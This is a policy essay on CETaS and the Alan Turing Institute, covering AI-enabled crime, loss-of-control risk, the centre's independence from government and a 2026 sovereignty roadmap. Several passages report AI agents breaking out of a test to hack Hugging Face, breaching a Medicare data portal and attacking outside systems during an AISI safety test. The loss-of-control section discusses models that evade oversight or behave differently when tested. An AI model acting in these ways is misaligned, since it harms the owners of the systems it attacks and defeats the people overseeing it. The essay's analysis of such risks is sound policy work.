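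CETaS's *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025) found that criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage but was accelerating in financial crime, child abuse material, phishing and romance scams. The research took four months and relied heavily on interviews with government, industry and law enforcement (Lancaster University, *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*). Its main proposal was an AI Crime Taskforce inside the National Crime Agency (NCA) to collect data from across UK law enforcement on how criminals use AI. The Home Office would fund the taskforce (UKAuthority, *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce*, 2025). The NCA promised to "closely examine" the recommendations (Digital Watch, *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning*), but this did not commit it to adopting them.

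The proposal for a taskforce to collect records of AI's part in crime also suggests that the police do not already keep good ones.

Posts by criminals suggest a slower change. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied discussion of AI up to the end of 2025 in a database of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They used software to find relevant posts and also read random samples, because the software's selection was skewed. Skilled criminals were using AI for routine coding, while beginners found ready-made scripts more useful than AI. The safety filters on mainstream chatbots seemed to help, since forum users complained after 2024 that it was hard to find a way round them that worked for more than a week.

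These findings conflict less than they seem to. Both studies found that AI was helping with romance scams and other high-volume fraud. The forums are open to anyone, so they reveal little about organised gangs or hostile states. CETaS's police interviewees probably knew more about the gangs, but they also had some incentive to describe a growing threat that needed resources. Both studies predate the models of 2026.

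The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* adds that the forum researchers worried more about legitimate companies adopting badly secured AI agents, which criminals could then attack with little skill. CETaS also warned in its 2023 report that fear of missing out would push organisations into unsuitable uses of AI. Neither danger is clearly misuse, since the organisations adopting the AI mean no harm.

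### Three places to start

One view is that governments should begin with harms that people already suffer. The National Crime Agency (2026) cites 1.66 million cases of card-not-present fraud in the first half of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier. In this type of fraud, criminals use stolen card details remotely. The figure doesn't show how much AI contributed, but it suggests how many victims a modest improvement could help. People who work on fraud can also find out fairly soon whether a measure worked. But by the time a harm shows up in the statistics, criminals already have the tools, and some disasters may not be preceded by smaller ones.

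CLTR argues for preparing before a disaster happens. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises CLTR's September 2025 report on the UK's readiness for AI emergencies, such as disruption to critical infrastructure. Emergency powers and trained staff take years to put in place, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. The head of MI5, Ken McCallum, has made a similar case for thinking ahead. In a speech that the House of Lords Library quotes, he distanced himself from "Hollywood movie scenarios" but said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential for harm.

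Hughes, Collier and Thomas are much more sceptical. They call scenarios in which AI breaks loose and seizes infrastructure "effectively science fiction", and argue that such talk attracts investment and encourages rules that only large companies can meet. Their point about incentives still deserves attention, but their dismissal of these scenarios looked much weaker after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The hack was far less serious than seizing a power grid, but the agents did break out of a test to carry it out.

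CETaS belongs only partly to the first camp. When it published its April 2026 report on the future of frontier AI, co-author Ardi Janjeva made an argument that CLTR could also have made. He said, as Horton reported, that a government that waits for the effects to appear loses its chance to shape them.

People who work on bias and social harm object that a security agenda leaves out too much, whether it puts present misuse or frontier risk first. This became a public argument in February 2025, when the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. techUK (2025) described a stronger focus on security, including national security. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech because it should concentrate on the most serious risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that this excluded bias from its scope. Peter Kyle,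 then technology secretary, said the change would help protect people from those who would use AI against the country's institutions and way of life.

Bias can do serious damage without an attacker. The CETaS–CLTR paper cited the Department for Work and Pensions' use of machine learning to predict which benefit claims might be fraudulent or incorrect. A mistake could leave a claimant without money for food. But people who test whether a model can hack may not be the right ones to examine a benefits system, and the equality and data protection regulators have legal powers that AISI lacks. Birtwistle's objection is strongest if those regulators don't take up the work.

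AISI still works on some present harms under its new name, although it has dropped bias from its agenda. It studies criminal misuse with government experts on serious crime, including the danger from models small enough to run on a phone. Its societal resilience work also covers AI tools that undermine learning in schools.

### How far misuse and frontier risk can be separated

Present misuse and frontier risk overlap most in hacking. AISI found that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months. If that is right, when a frontier test gives a worrying result, the police and companies have perhaps half a year to prepare before criminals could have the same ability.

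CETaS had anticipated part of this. A 2024 paper, cited in CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks*, covered how to evaluate malicious AI capabilities and spot turning points in risk. The 2025 crime report warned that criminals were exploiting new open-weight systems with fewer guardrails, and linked this to Chinese progress in frontier AI, according to Decision Marketing's *Alan Turing Institute calls for new AI Crime Taskforce*. However, access to capable AI does not guarantee that people will use it, since many of the beginners on the forums had capable chatbots and still preferred old scripts.

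Claude Mythos Preview shows how quickly the warning time can shrink. Anthropic restricted it in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The jump in exploitation matters a good deal to defenders because many known flaws stay unpatched for months, and the skill needed to attack them offers some protection. At the usual lag, open models would catch up with Mythos between August and November 2026, although a model so far ahead of the trend may take longer to match.

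In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the kind of act people usually fear from criminals. The government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). Better security on the portal would have helped against a human or an AI intruder, but the threat of prison would have deterred only a human. A red line against using agents in critical systems would not have helped, because the agent came from outside. The three-month delay is a good argument for the incident reporting that CETaS and CLTR proposed in 2023.

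Ranking present misuse against frontier risk makes little sense for hacking. Frontier tests help to forecast misuse, and testers learn from real crimes which abilities to look for. This is much less true of child abuse imagery or romance scams. Older and cheaper models are already good enough for both, so the police would gain little from an early look at the next frontier model.

### Loss of control

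Most protections against misuse, such as arrests and account closures, assume that a person is the problem. If an AI system itself evades oversight, its developers need better ways to make it pursue the aims they intended, monitoring that doesn't depend on the system's own reports, and a reliable way to shut it down. Testing also becomes harder, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one. AISI treats this as a separate field. According to techUK, AISI's May 2025 research agenda made alignment and control one of three priority areas.

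Experts have not agreed on what "loss of control" covers. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, says policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of the term, and has proposed a classification. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a scale of severity, with level five meaning that corrective measures no longer work and the harm is widespread. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, so officials could watch for early signs much as they do with crime. If it came suddenly, they would have little chance to practise responding.

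Even specialists can fail to contain an agent. In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Ciaran Martin, who formerly led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, discusses a 2026 case in which agents attacked outside systems while AISI was running a safety test of Anthropic and OpenAI tools. Martin is wary of the "frenzy" that followed, and a badly contained test is much less alarming than an agent that nobody can stop. But AISI probably has more experience of such tests than any other public body, and most organisations that use agents will be less careful.

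CETaS has published little on loss of control and does not appear to have devoted a report to it. The 2023 paper with CLTR briefly discusses misalignment, noting that no known method ensures that an AI system will follow its designer's exact intentions. In the generative AI report a few months later, Janjeva and colleagues set conditions for autonomous agents in national security work: a human in the loop, a record of the agent's actions, and a written account of the worst it could do. The April 2026 report called for secure sandboxes for testing advanced systems and a standing body to assess AI for national security. Both could help, but according to Horton, the report's main concern was the UK's strategic advantage.

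CETaS could do useful work here without access to unreleased models. It could run a tabletop exercise like the one in its 2024 intelligence study, but about an AI agent loose in a government network. The exercise could show who has the authority to shut the agent down and how long they would take to do so.

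## How independent CETaS is of the government it advises

The government has called CETaS independent, and the centre's director has called its research independent. That could mean that the government doesn't pay for the work, doesn't choose the questions or can't stop publication, or that the researchers will reach conclusions the government dislikes. A centre can be independent in one of these ways but not the others.

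### Money, questions, publication and findings

CETaS is probably least independent in its funding. The Turing's core grant comes from a public research council, and GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the centre's best-known study. The Turing is also a partner in a government-backed AI security laboratory, which began in November 2024 with more than £8 million of public money (Horton, 2024, *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security*). Some of the centre's work has other backers, such as Imperial College London, which supported the paper on the assurance market.

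It is unclear how much of CETaS's own budget comes from each source. The split matters for its independence because a research council awards grants at some distance from ministers, while an agency that commissions a study sets the question and can decide not to commission another.

Government bodies set some of the centre's research questions directly and influence others through its quarterly meetings. Asking officials what they need to know is a sensible way to avoid useless research, but few officials would propose studying whether their own agency should give up a power.

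There is much less public evidence on who can block publication. Janjeva and colleagues state in a disclaimer in their 2023 paper with CLTR that the views are their own, but a sponsor could still have read a draft, asked for cuts or held a veto. The Council on Geostrategy, another UK think tank, offers a firmer guarantee. Under its *Ethics and Funding* policy, it asks donors and clients to accept its intellectual independence by contract before a project starts.

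CETaS could publish a similar clause, with an exception for secrets. The agencies have good reason to check that a report doesn't expose a source or a method. But outsiders can't tell whether a cut was made to protect a source or to spare somebody embarrassment.

The findings are more encouraging about CETaS's independence, because they do more than flatter its sponsors. The 2023 paper described the UK as "inadequately resilient" to AI risks. In 2025 CETaS found that the police were poorly equipped for AI-enabled crime. In April 2026 its researchers warned that other countries could outpace the UK in the next phase of AI, as Horton reported.

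But most of this criticism is that the state does too little, which officials who want a bigger budget can accept. A recommendation that an agency stop doing something it values would be a harder test of independence. CETaS has come closest with its proposals to accredit AI systems used in intelligence analysis and to keep autonomous agents out of parts of critical infrastructure, both of which would restrict what public bodies may do. RUSI went further when it objected to the security community's growing control over who may use frontier models. CETaS does not seem to have published anything comparable.

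### The case for staying close, and the case against

The best argument for closeness to government is that some evidence isn't available any other way. The senior officials in the 2024 tabletop exercise would probably not have let a campaign group watch them. Closeness also makes the research more relevant, because an outsider can easily spend a year on a problem that the agencies have already solved. And a recommendation is more likely to be adopted if the person who must act on it asked for the study.

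CETaS had official backing from its launch, where Paul Killworth, the national security science adviser, praised it as "an innovative approach", according to techUK. Officials who hear such praise from a senior colleague are more likely to agree to an interview.

Of these benefits, uptake has the least evidence behind it, whereas the costs of closeness arise whether or not officials act on the advice:

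- Choice of topics. A study that nobody commissions leaves no trace, so readers can't detect this bias by looking at what CETaS has published.

- Self-censorship. Nobody has to apply any pressure. A researcher whose next project depends on security clearance and willing interviewees has a reason to soften a sentence, and may not notice doing it.

- Findings that outsiders can't check, because the interviewees are anonymous.

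These drawbacks matter more on some subjects than on others. CETaS and its sponsors both want to know the truth about foreign states and criminals, although an agency may also gain from exaggerating a threat. When the subject is the agencies' own conduct, their interests and the public's can differ. Readers can therefore reasonably trust CETaS more on hostile states' use of AI than on whether GCHQ handles personal data proportionately.

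### How ministers changed the Turing

The Turing, CETaS's parent, changed course even though ministers had little formal power over it. UnHerd (2025) pointed out that August that ministers did not choose the Turing's chief executive or chair, set its strategy or have any say in its governance. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), its main funder, held most of the power. By law, ministers could not interfere in the council's funding decisions once they had approved the strategy of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that oversees the council.

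In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the Turing's chair to demand new leadership and a switch to defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" (Milmo, 2025, *Minister demands defence-led overhaul of leading AI institute*). He wrote that non-defence activity "would need to be reoriented" to serve the same ends (Computer Weekly, *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*).

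The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure on 4 September. She had held the post since 2023 and said it was the right time for new leadership, but Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) connected her departure with political pressure. Two weeks later a minister, Lord Vallance, told the House of Lords that the Turing still had too broad a portfolio and that the government was working with UKRI and the Turing to deliver Kyle's vision (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). This is an odd way to talk about an independent charity, and it suggests that ministers' influence over future funding mattered more than the legal limits on their power.

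The Turing tried at first to keep working across several fields. The programme it announced in October 2025 covered defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health (Horton, 2025, *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities*). The security part included a new mission to protect the UK from cyber-attacks, and National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute announces new programme to defend UK against cyber-attacks* listed CETaS among the existing work in this area. The Turing also asked Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore, how it could best support the government's ambitions for AI in defence and intelligence.

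Critics thought research on society was losing out. Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* described a staff meeting held after Innes resigned. The Turing's leaders reportedly said health and environment work might continue with money from outside government, but later said the institute had to focus on the government's priorities. They also allegedly told staff that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy.

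The Turing replied that it was responding to a national need for more work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, and that it would continue high-impact work on the environment and health. It gave no such assurance about digital society or policy, which were also part of the complaint. If work like the Turing's surveys with the Ada Lovelace Institute shrinks, CETaS will have fewer colleagues whose research starts with the people a technology affects, and it is not well placed to do that research itself.

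Lib Dem Voice's *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D* makes the more practical objection that the UK already has specialist bodies for defence AI, and that a converted civilian institute lacks the infrastructure and clearances to join them. This objection is weak for CETaS, whose staff already need to be eligible for clearance.

UKRI published its own review in April 2026. The panel found clear evidence of scientific excellence at the Turing, but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. It recommended:

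- a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence
- clearer governance and a more open way of setting priorities
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer work with key stakeholders, including seats for them on the board
- a framework for value for money, agreed with EPSRC.

The review makes it harder to dismiss the overhaul as a minister's whim. Taxpayers fund the Turing as a national institute, and the government is entitled to ask what the country gets for the money. The recommendations could strengthen independence, because external scientists could object if the Turing shaped its research to please officials. They could also weaken it if board seats went mainly to the defence and intelligence bodies that use the research.

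The Turing's new chief executive, George Williamson, came from HMGCC, a government body that builds technology for national security. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that he has called national resilience the Turing's main focus, from guarding critical systems to spotting state-backed disinformation. CETaS has worked on disinformation since its launch, so it should do well under him. But Williamson has said that he has seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities some people in the industry assign to AI wiping out humanity. That view is defensible, and nothing suggests that he has imposed it on anyone, but a CETaS researcher proposing a project on loss of control might now expect more difficulty winning support for it.

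UKRI wanted the Turing to produce a plan with measures of success by September 2026, followed by an independent assessment. The Turing does not appear to have published the plan, so it is unclear how it would affect CETaS. Recent job advertisements show the general direction. The September advertisement *Chief Technology Officer* described the Turing's mission as securing "the UK's national resilience for the age of AI", while still calling the Turing "independent". An October advertisement listed its strategic areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research, but omitted health, which had been one of its three priorities a year earlier.

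Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reports that a review found "positive progress" on value for money at the end of November. This may be the assessment that UKRI promised.

CETaS gained from the overhaul because it already did the kind of work ministers wanted. Its funding is safer as a result, but it is no more independent of government. Its staff have seen that ministers with no formal control over the Turing could get it a new chief executive and a new mission within about a year.

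### The sovereignty roadmap

CETaS published *Delivering the UK's AI Future: A Sovereignty Roadmap for 2030* in November 2026. AI sovereignty is a country's ability to control the AI it relies on, or to keep working if it loses access to foreign systems. In June 2026, for example, the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's top models, as Stan noted.

The roadmap favours fallbacks over self-sufficiency. To be self-sufficient, Britain would need its own advanced chips, data centres and frontier models, which would cost far more than it is likely to spend. With fallbacks, it would keep using the best foreign models and have a less capable alternative ready in case it lost access, much as a hospital buys electricity from the grid but keeps a generator for its operating theatres.

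A two-supplier rule applies this idea to purchasing, so that the loss of one AI supplier doesn't stop a service. It should protect well against a supplier going bankrupt or raising its prices. It offers less protection against a foreign government, because one order from Washington could cut off two American suppliers. For the most important services, at least one of the two should be a supplier that such an order couldn't cut off.

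The roadmap also proposes a British open-weight model, with a first build in late 2027. Once British organisations held copies of the weights, no foreign government could switch the model off. The model would probably be well behind the frontier by then, but a fallback only has to be good enough to keep essential services running. Those services would need to practise switching to it, since an untested fallback may fail when they need it. Criminals could download the model too, which would add to the problem for investigators that George Balston described at RUSI.

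Britain could get some of this protection sooner by storing copies of foreign open-weight models. The argument for building a new model depends largely on trust, because users who know little about how a model was trained can't be sure what is hidden in it. The decision also depends on what British companies can supply. Cosine, a company in the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme, is already training a coding model called Lumen Sovereign for late 2026, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. The Turing is also involved in that project.

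The Turing says it could take a central technical role in the programme that its own centre recommends. This is a conflict of interest, even if everyone involved is honest. Kyle had told the Turing to work on sovereign capabilities, and UKRI had told it to prove its value. A national model programme would help it do both.

The Turing had also begun preparing for such work before the roadmap appeared. On 10 October, Williamson said in an interview that the institute could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. On 23 October, nearly four weeks before the roadmap, it advertised for a scientist to lead research on sovereign language models. The duties listed in the advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, include "medium-scale pre-training", which means training models from scratch, and helping to secure funding and computing power. A CETaS researcher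 who concluded that Britain should simply adapt foreign models would have undercut a plan the institute was already hiring for.

There are good reasons not to assume that the Turing dictated the answer. CETaS had published a report on AI sovereignty by September, so its interest in the subject predates Williamson's interview. The Turing was open about the role it might play. A call for self-sufficiency would have justified a much larger programme, so the preference for fallbacks looks like a real judgement about what the country can afford.

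Other bodies share CETaS's worry about dependence. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, warned that the UK risked becoming merely a high-value customer for AI, according to Daws (2026), in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper publicised by the University of Surrey, draws a parallel with satellite navigation, where fear of losing the American GPS signal led Europe to fund its own system, Galileo. It predicts that unexplained limits on AI exports will cause the same costly duplication, even among allies.

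There is less agreement on the remedy. IPPR, which has no institute that might build a model, wants Britain to pool its capabilities with other middle powers. The roadmap's diagnosis is therefore fairly hard to dismiss as self-interested, but its proposal for a British model deserves more scepticism.

The roadmap is a poor test of whether CETaS will contradict the government, because it mostly supports what ministers already wanted. Ministers had a £1.1 billion sovereignty plan before the roadmap came out, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. In October the chancellor announced a package to help home-grown AI firms expand, according to HM Treasury. CETaS's independence from the Turing is a more immediate question, and a promise from GCHQ never to interfere with a report would not help answer it.

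The roadmap would have the government's AI Taskforce convene the model programme. Patrick Vallance has chaired the taskforce since July 2026 (Saran, 2026, *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair*). As a minister he defended Kyle's plan to turn the Turing towards sovereign capability, so he may be inclined to give the Turing the technical role. Before that happens, the taskforce should ask somebody outside the Turing to compare the cost of a new British model with that of adapting an existing one, and then let other universities and companies compete for the role.
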